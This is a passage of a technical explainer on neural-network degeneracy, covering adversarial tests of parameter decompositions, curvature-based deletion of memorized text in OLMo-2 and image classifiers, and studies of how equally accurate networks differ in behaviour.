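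In real models too, replacement parts trained to match the output under one arrangement can do much worse under another. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders, which are separate networks that replace parts of a model, to stand in for its fully connected blocks. Some were trained to match the model's final output while each read the original model's activations. Under that arrangement, the best of them raised the loss by only 0.18 nats. When each instead read activations already altered by the transcoders before it, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 nats. The parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under every arrangement tested.

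Random masks test many combinations and would test them all given unlimited samples and an error of exactly zero, but the error is never exactly zero. The cancelling pair's divergence averages about 0.14 nats under random masks, a seventh of its worst case, and the gap between the average and the worst case can be far wider with thousands of pieces. After Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, an adversary could find permitted masks whose outputs were worse than random.

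### How far the adversary gets

Training against an adversary helps, but how much it helps depends on how long the search runs. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition on 128 texts of 512 tokens each. The adversary could alter only what the importances marked as unneeded.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model, in nats |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
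| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would be about 8 nats from the original, if the original's average uncertainty is close to its loss. By 160 steps, the adversary has made the model much worse than this uniform model, using only changes that are supposed to make no difference. The paper calls the decomposition somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160. Calling it somewhat robust to 20 steps is a little generous, because a divergence of 0.83 nats is more than three times the rough figure for two models trained from different seeds.

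As a rule of thumb, Bushnaq and colleagues shrink the step size as the number of steps grows, so that the adversary can tune its masks more precisely. They think much better robustness is achievable, but they don't want complete robustness.

### Why full robustness would be too strict

The argument starts from the interference that superposition causes. Contributions from idle circuits have mixed signs and mostly cancel on a normal run, but an adversary with complete freedom can remove the negative ones and keep the positive ones.

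Suppose 10,000 idle pieces each add or subtract 0.002 from the score of one of two equally likely tokens. Masking them at random typically shifts the score by about 0.1, which gives an average divergence of 0.002 nats. Removing only the 5,000 or so negative contributions shifts it by 10, which gives a divergence of 4.3 nats. If this larger divergence counted against the decomposition, every idle piece would become "needed" on every input, leaving nothing to simplify. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to say that the network isn't really using those pieces, though they concede in a footnote that the pieces are somewhat involved.

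They make the adversary use the same r for a given piece on every text in the batch. (The masks still vary from position to position, because the importances do.) A mask tuned to the interference on one input then fails on the others, where the signs are different. A real defect, such as a lookup table, does damage on many inputs, so the adversary can still expose it. They justify this by how people would use a decomposition. Someone trying to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove one fixed set of pieces and expect the model to behave as before on everything else. That set would be very unlikely to match the interference on some unrelated sentence, and if it did, the model would do worse only on that sentence.

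The remedy should work very well against pure noise. In the example with 10,000 idle pieces, if the signs are unrelated across the 65,536 positions in the test batch, random-matrix theory implies that any shared choice of masks can cause an average divergence of at most about 0.01 nats, compared with 4.3 nats for a choice tuned to one position.

This makes the 40.2 nats harder to dismiss, because the adversary was already sharing its masks across the batch when it reached that figure. Simple interference like that in the example can't account for it. Interference in a real model might have a larger effect, since it passes through several layers and isn't independent from one sentence to the next. Applying the masks found on one batch to new texts would help show whether interference is the cause. If the damage carried over, the decomposition would have a systematic fault of the kind that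 shared masks are meant to expose.

Training and pruning restrict the adversary differently. During training, it has a separate r for every batch slot and position, carries these values from one batch to the next, and updates them three times per batch. Each slot keeps receiving new text, which should prevent the adversary from tuning r closely to any one passage. When pruning for a single prompt, there are no other inputs to share r across, so the adversary controls only the pieces that the original decomposition marked as in use on that prompt, and the rest get random masks.

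### Is the criterion well defined?

The strict version is well defined for a given decomposition and a single input. A set of pieces is unneeded if no permitted choice of masks moves the output by more than the cut-off. Bushnaq and colleagues reject this version. Once the adversary has to share its choices across a batch, whether a piece is needed on one text depends on the other texts in the batch, and the measured answer also depends on the number of search steps.

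Bushnaq and colleagues say they would ideally use the same r for the whole dataset, if that were feasible. The criterion would then be the average KL divergence over the data, maximised over r. This takes the worst case over masks but still averages over inputs, so it dilutes rare behaviour. The search can only give a lower bound on this maximum, as with worst-case inputs.

Even an exact test wouldn't always determine which components are needed. In the example where the output stops rising at 1, either component can be removed but not both. Importances of 1 and 0 pass the test, as do 0 and 1. Importances of ½ and ½ also pass, because s then never falls below 1. Which of these has the lowest importance penalty depends on the power p. With p = 2, the even split has a penalty of 0.5, compared with 1 for the uneven solutions. With p = 0.4, the even split's penalty is 1.52, so the uneven solutions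 are preferred, but nothing favors one of them over the other. Bushnaq and colleagues lower p from 2 to 0.4 during training.

The answer also depends on what counts as one component. If the +3 and the −3 are separate components, both are needed. If they form a single component, a mask can only shrink them together, so their effects always cancel and the component is unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces only after training, and acknowledge that this makes their test somewhat stricter than necessary.

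Early evidence suggests that the outputs don't also determine the right grouping. In an informal experiment report, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner grouped the pieces of 20 toy decompositions with known mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, grouping pieces that are needed on the same inputs scored 0.99, while grouping pieces with similar effects on the output, as measured by the Fisher matrix, scored −0.01. The Fisher grouping also did worse on the 67-million-weight model, as measured by the KL divergence that resulted from keeping only some of the groups.

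Repeating the whole procedure doesn't produce the same pieces either. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the model with several random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average similarity for whole pieces was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. For single directions, the decomposition scored about 0.5, while transcoders trained to match activations layer by layer scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many decompositions may be equally faithful to the same network. If so, the criterion can rule out bad decompositions but can't identify a single correct one, and the figure of 205 pieces per position describes one acceptable decomposition under one search budget.

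They also suggest replacing each component's near-binary importance with a cut-off, the smallest output change one would have to tolerate to leave that component out. For component B in the toy network, the cut-off would be 0.083 nats. A reader could then choose how detailed an account they want, from a few components that roughly reproduce the prediction to nearly all of them.

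## What happened when flat directions were removed or followed

Parameter decomposition identifies the weights needed for a single input. Other experiments have removed or followed flat directions for every input at once. Removing a direction deletes the part of the trained weights that lies along it, while following it moves the weights along it. The effects can differ, as in the earlier weight-decay example.

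### Deleting the flattest part of a language model

To find where a language model stores text it has memorized word for word, Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC to estimate the curvature along each direction uᵢvⱼᵀ in a weight matrix W. The component of W along that direction is uᵢᵀWvⱼ. They kept the components for the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two matrices in each of three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B.

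They tested the edit on 500 training passages that the original model could continue exactly for 48 tokens, given the preceding 64. They also used 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model had memorized. For comparison, they ran BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that trains a mask over the weights to make a model forget given passages. They also tried a simpler edit that deleted the components with the smallest singular values, which contribute least to the matrix.

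| | Original | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet | Small singular values deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Quotations reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 | 22.49 |
| Rise in loss on that text, in nats | 0 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

(Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss.)

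The K-FAC edit removed most of the memorized text, including quotations that weren't used to tune it. The method doesn't require a list of passages to forget, although Merullo and colleagues did use memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. But when they perturbed the position of the prompts, the edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens of a passage, up from 6.6, and they don't claim to have erased anything completely.

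Deleting small singular values, which doesn't use curvature, worked about as well on this model. That weakens the case that curvature is what picks out memorized text. In a version of the model with one billion weights, K-FAC did better, leaving 27.7% of the quotations compared with 39.6% for deleting small singular values, at a similar perplexity.

The edit affected some abilities much more than others.

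| Test | Original | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA with the source article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
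| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% | 56.8% |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% | 45.2% |

In one word problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly up to 20 + 80 + 160, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the original model had memorized such sums or arithmetic needs narrow, precise directions in the weights.

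Logical reasoning held up well, but the apparent gains amount to only about a dozen questions per test and could be chance. The paper's example of improved reasoning also contains an error. Given the expression "False or not (True) and False", the edited model correctly answers False, but only after wrongly concluding that "False or not (True)" is true.

### Which labels the gradients used

Merullo and colleagues explain in their background section that they drew each token from the model's own predictions, as the Fisher matrix requires. They computed cross-entropy on these drawn tokens, so they were not approximating the empirical Fisher. The edit therefore deleted directions that K-FAC ranked as output-flat on average over the training text, and the correct next tokens did not affect the ranking.

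(The equation printed there averages over labels from the dataset and equates the result with the average curvature of the loss. In general, that equality requires labels drawn from the model.)

They did not rank the same components by the curvature of the training loss, so it is unclear whether a loss-based ranking would have led them to delete the same ones. It might not have, because the residual term can supply most of the curvature in directions that are nearly flat under the Fisher matrix.

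The deleted components were also flat only individually. The edit kept 60% of the estimated curvature and deleted the other 40%, which was spread over a very large number of directions. The resulting rise of 0.18 nats is about 67 times the standard deviation between training seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues found in a much smaller model. Many of the directions would probably fall within a cut-off of 0.01 nats if deleted individually, but the whole edit clearly exceeds it.

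Merullo and colleagues compared outputs using the ten most probable tokens at each position instead of KL divergence. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the original model, the K-FAC edit scored 0.91 and BalancedSubnet 0.97. BalancedSubnet therefore stayed closer to the original in its top predictions, although the K-FAC edit stayed closer in loss. The comparison is rough because the formula, as printed, gives a perfect score whenever both models have the same top ten tokens, regardless of their order or probabilities, so KL divergence might rank the two edits differently.

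Averages hide large differences in behavior here too. After editing with BalancedSubnet, the model often answered the opening of a memorized passage by repeating the word "measure", but this hardly affects the average overlap because such openings are rare in ordinary text. The losses of the two edited models differ by only 0.03 nats, yet their scores on word problems differ by 16 points. Some of this discrepancy may arise because the losses were measured on ordinary text rather than word problems.

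### Why memorized text can look flat

To explain their result, Merullo and colleagues argue that each memorized passage is very sensitive to a few directions of its own. These directions matter to hardly any other text, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from their employer, Goodfire, states more simply that changing the weights along a flat direction alters the loss on very few examples.

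Suppose 1,000 memorized passages each have a curvature of 100 along a private direction and zero along the others' private directions. Averaged over all the passages, each private direction has a curvature of 0.1. A direction that all the passages share, with a curvature of 1 on each, has an average of 1. The shared direction is therefore ten times steeper on average, although each private direction is 100 times steeper on its own passage. Ranking directions by their highest curvature on any single passage would put the private directions first.

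Merullo and colleagues write that these private directions "largely cancel" in the average. In the Fisher matrix, averaging only dilutes them, which is enough to make them look flat.

The pattern of lost facts fits this explanation. The edited model's accuracy on the relation between companies and their chief executives, one of the rarest in the test, fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. (The frequency ranking came from an earlier model with different training data.)

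There is less direct evidence that each memorized passage is sharply curved in weight space. Part of the support comes from Garg, Ravikumar and Roy. Their paper *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* found that curvature captures how strongly a network has memorized an image. Merullo and colleagues mention in a footnote that this is curvature with respect to the image's pixels, not the weights, but they consider the distinction unimportant for their point. It matters for degeneracy because a network can react sharply to a small change in an image without reacting sharply to a small change in its weights.

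A confident prediction can also look flat without any averaging. With two possible tokens, the curvature of the KL divergence with respect to a score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first token. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.001 at p = 0.999. If a model has memorized a passage and predicts every token with probability near 1, the passage contributes very little curvature, even along the directions that store it. Deleting those directions could still ruin the prediction, because a deletion is a large change. Dilution and confidence would both move memorized text towards the flat end, and the language-model results can't separate the two effects.

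### Image classifiers with false labels

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can add false labels that a network can learn only by memorizing. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier with 86 million weights on images, 10% of which had random labels. They deleted the flattest directions from the fully connected blocks in its first and last layers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
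| False labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| True labels given to the same images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The edit changed the outputs on the falsely labelled images considerably, and accuracy on new images improved. The edit would look like damage if judged by KL divergence from the original network on the falsely labelled images, or by the training loss, which is computed partly on the false labels. Only a test on correctly labelled data would show the improvement.

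In classifiers trained with more weight decay, steep and flat directions generally differed more in how strongly they responded to memorized and ordinary images. Weight decay evidently doesn't remove all content from the flat directions.

K-FAC can estimate curvature inaccurately. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* by computing the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of a small image classifier. They too used only the Fisher matrix, so their results concern output-flat directions.

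One experiment used a training set of 50,000 real images and 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping only the 45 steepest directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on the real images but about 30% on the noise. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as more directions were kept, so no cut-off could separate the two. An average over all layers would hide this difference between layers.

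In another experiment, they gave false labels to 10% of the real images. The steepest directions favoured the true labels much more clearly when they computed the Fisher matrix on correctly labelled images alone. When they included the falsely labelled images, the separation weakened in some layers and largely disappeared for the network as a whole. This is probably because directions needed only for the false labels can be flat on the correctly labelled images but become steeper when the falsely labelled ones are included. If many of the falsely labelled images share a direction, averaging over all the data reduces its curvature only about tenfold, since those images make up 10% of the data.

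Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each image contributes to the curvature of each direction in the first layer. The noise images contributed mainly to the flattest directions, as the averaging account predicts. The falsely labelled images contributed a constant share from the steepest directions to the flattest. Memorized examples therefore don't always contribute mainly to the flattest directions, even where deleting flat directions affects them more.

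To test whether memorized images have directions of their own, they then computed the Fisher matrix on one image at a time and removed its steepest directions from the weights. For falsely labelled images, removing nine such directions left accuracy on the whole group at 99.8%, but the network gave the targeted images their true labels more often than their false ones. For noise images, removing nine directions chosen for one image lowered accuracy on the whole set to 75.6%. The claim that each memorized item has its own directions therefore fits the results well for false labels but only partly for noise images.

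Deleting flat directions can also improve a network's performance on new problems. Bernstein and colleagues trained a three-block transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The network first became good at unfamiliar rules, then got worse at them as it memorized the rules in its training set. Deleting the flat part of the second block's fully connected weights recovered about half of the lost performance on unfamiliar rules. The same edit to that block's attention weights made the network worse.

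### Moving along flat directions

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) followed flat directions of the training loss. They trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points arranged in a spiral in a plane. The network was small enough for them to compute the full Hessian and all its eigenvectors. They moved the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the trained weight vector, in a random direction within the space of the 500 flattest eigenvectors. The changed network gave every point the same label as before. A step of only 0.1 within the space of the three steepest eigenvectors visibly moved the boundary between the classes.

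Here, directions that were flat in the loss were also flat in the predicted labels, even over a long step. Maddox and colleagues conclude that such directions contain no additional information about the function the network computes. They prove that in linear models with more weights than data points, moving along the flattest directions leaves every prediction on the training data unchanged.

As with the digit classifiers of Matveev and colleagues, part of the result follows from having fewer gradients than weights. If there are two classes, at least 1,181 of the 2,181 directions have zero curvature in the Fisher matrix. The experiment also showed that the labels stayed the same over a long distance, both at and between the training points.

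The spiral experiment is a weak test of whether the two definitions agree. A network that fits its training data well has a small residual term, so its Hessian and Fisher matrix should be close. Comparing only labels can also miss changes in the underlying probabilities. And a spiral of 1,000 points contains nothing like a passage that occurs once in a vast corpus. The experiment is therefore compatible with the language-model edit, because a flat direction can be harmless on every typical input and still store information required for a rare one.

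Maddox and colleagues summarize the whole spectrum with the effective dimensionality,

N = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + z),

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than z counts as nearly one dimension and a much smaller one as nearly zero, so z acts as a gradual cut-off on curvature. The formula matches the earlier result for the sampler that estimates the learning coefficient. With a quadratic loss and very short steps, the sampler's estimate is half of N, with z equal to the penalty γ divided by the inverse temperature τ. The effective dimensionality and twice the estimated learning coefficient are then the same number.

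### Networks with equal loss and different behaviour

Maddox and colleagues note that their flat directions differ from other low-loss regions, in which researchers had found varied models, and they don't claim that all low-loss weights give the same function. Researchers who study mode connectivity look for low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Bernstein and colleagues cite several papers as evidence that flat directions connect minima in this way.

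If the networks at the two ends of the path give different outputs on some input, the outputs must change somewhere along the path, even if the loss stays constant. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the earlier example, where a network swapped its predictions of 0.8 and 0.5 at constant loss.

Networks with equal loss can behave differently whether or not a low-loss path connects them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They varied arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every application, they found evidence that models with equivalent held-out performance behaved differently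 on stress tests, which check for specific behaviours that the ordinary test doesn't measure.

Stratified and shifted stress tests can expose different faults in a definition of "no difference" between networks. A stratified test splits ordinary test data into groups, for example by patients' skin type, and compares the networks' accuracy within each group. It can reveal differences that cancel out in the overall average. A shifted test uses new data, such as images with added noise. Even an output-based definition would miss differences on this data unless its inputs included such images.

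D'Amour and colleagues add that requiring the right behaviour on these tests need not reduce ordinary performance. If so, some of the models with equally low loss already behave as required, but training cannot select them by loss alone.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) used a larger set of experiments to measure how far such models differ. Huang and Rajan trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. The four tasks included holding a value in memory and tracking a position. They trained each network until its error reached a threshold set for its task, so networks trained on the same task had similar training losses. They then compared the networks' internal activity, their responses to sequences twice as long as those in training, and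 their recurrent weights. Before comparing weights, they matched up neurons so that networks differing only in the order of their neurons would count as the same.

| Change | Internal activity | Behaviour on longer sequences | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | more alike | less alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
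| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

(Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal representations instead of relying on its random starting features. One sentence in Huang and Rajan's text describes its effect on behaviour the other way round, but their heading, figure caption and later discussion agree with the table.)

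Networks trained on harder tasks behaved more alike on new inputs, even though their weights were further apart. The distance between two networks' weights is therefore a poor measure of how differently they behave. Similar internal activity does not guarantee similar behavior either. With stronger feature learning, the networks' activity on the training task became more alike, but their responses to longer sequences diverged. Huang and Rajan suspect that strong feature learning makes networks overfit the training task.

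Huang and Rajan call the differences in weights between trained networks "weight degeneracy", but these differences don't measure how freely the weights of any one network can change. Huang and Rajan suggest that a harder task confines each solution to a thinner region of weight space and places those regions further apart. If so, each network would have fewer flat directions even as the distances between networks grew.

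Some of the measured distance may also not affect the outputs. The networks use tanh, and matching the neurons doesn't undo the sign flips that tanh allows, so two networks that compute the same function can still appear far apart.
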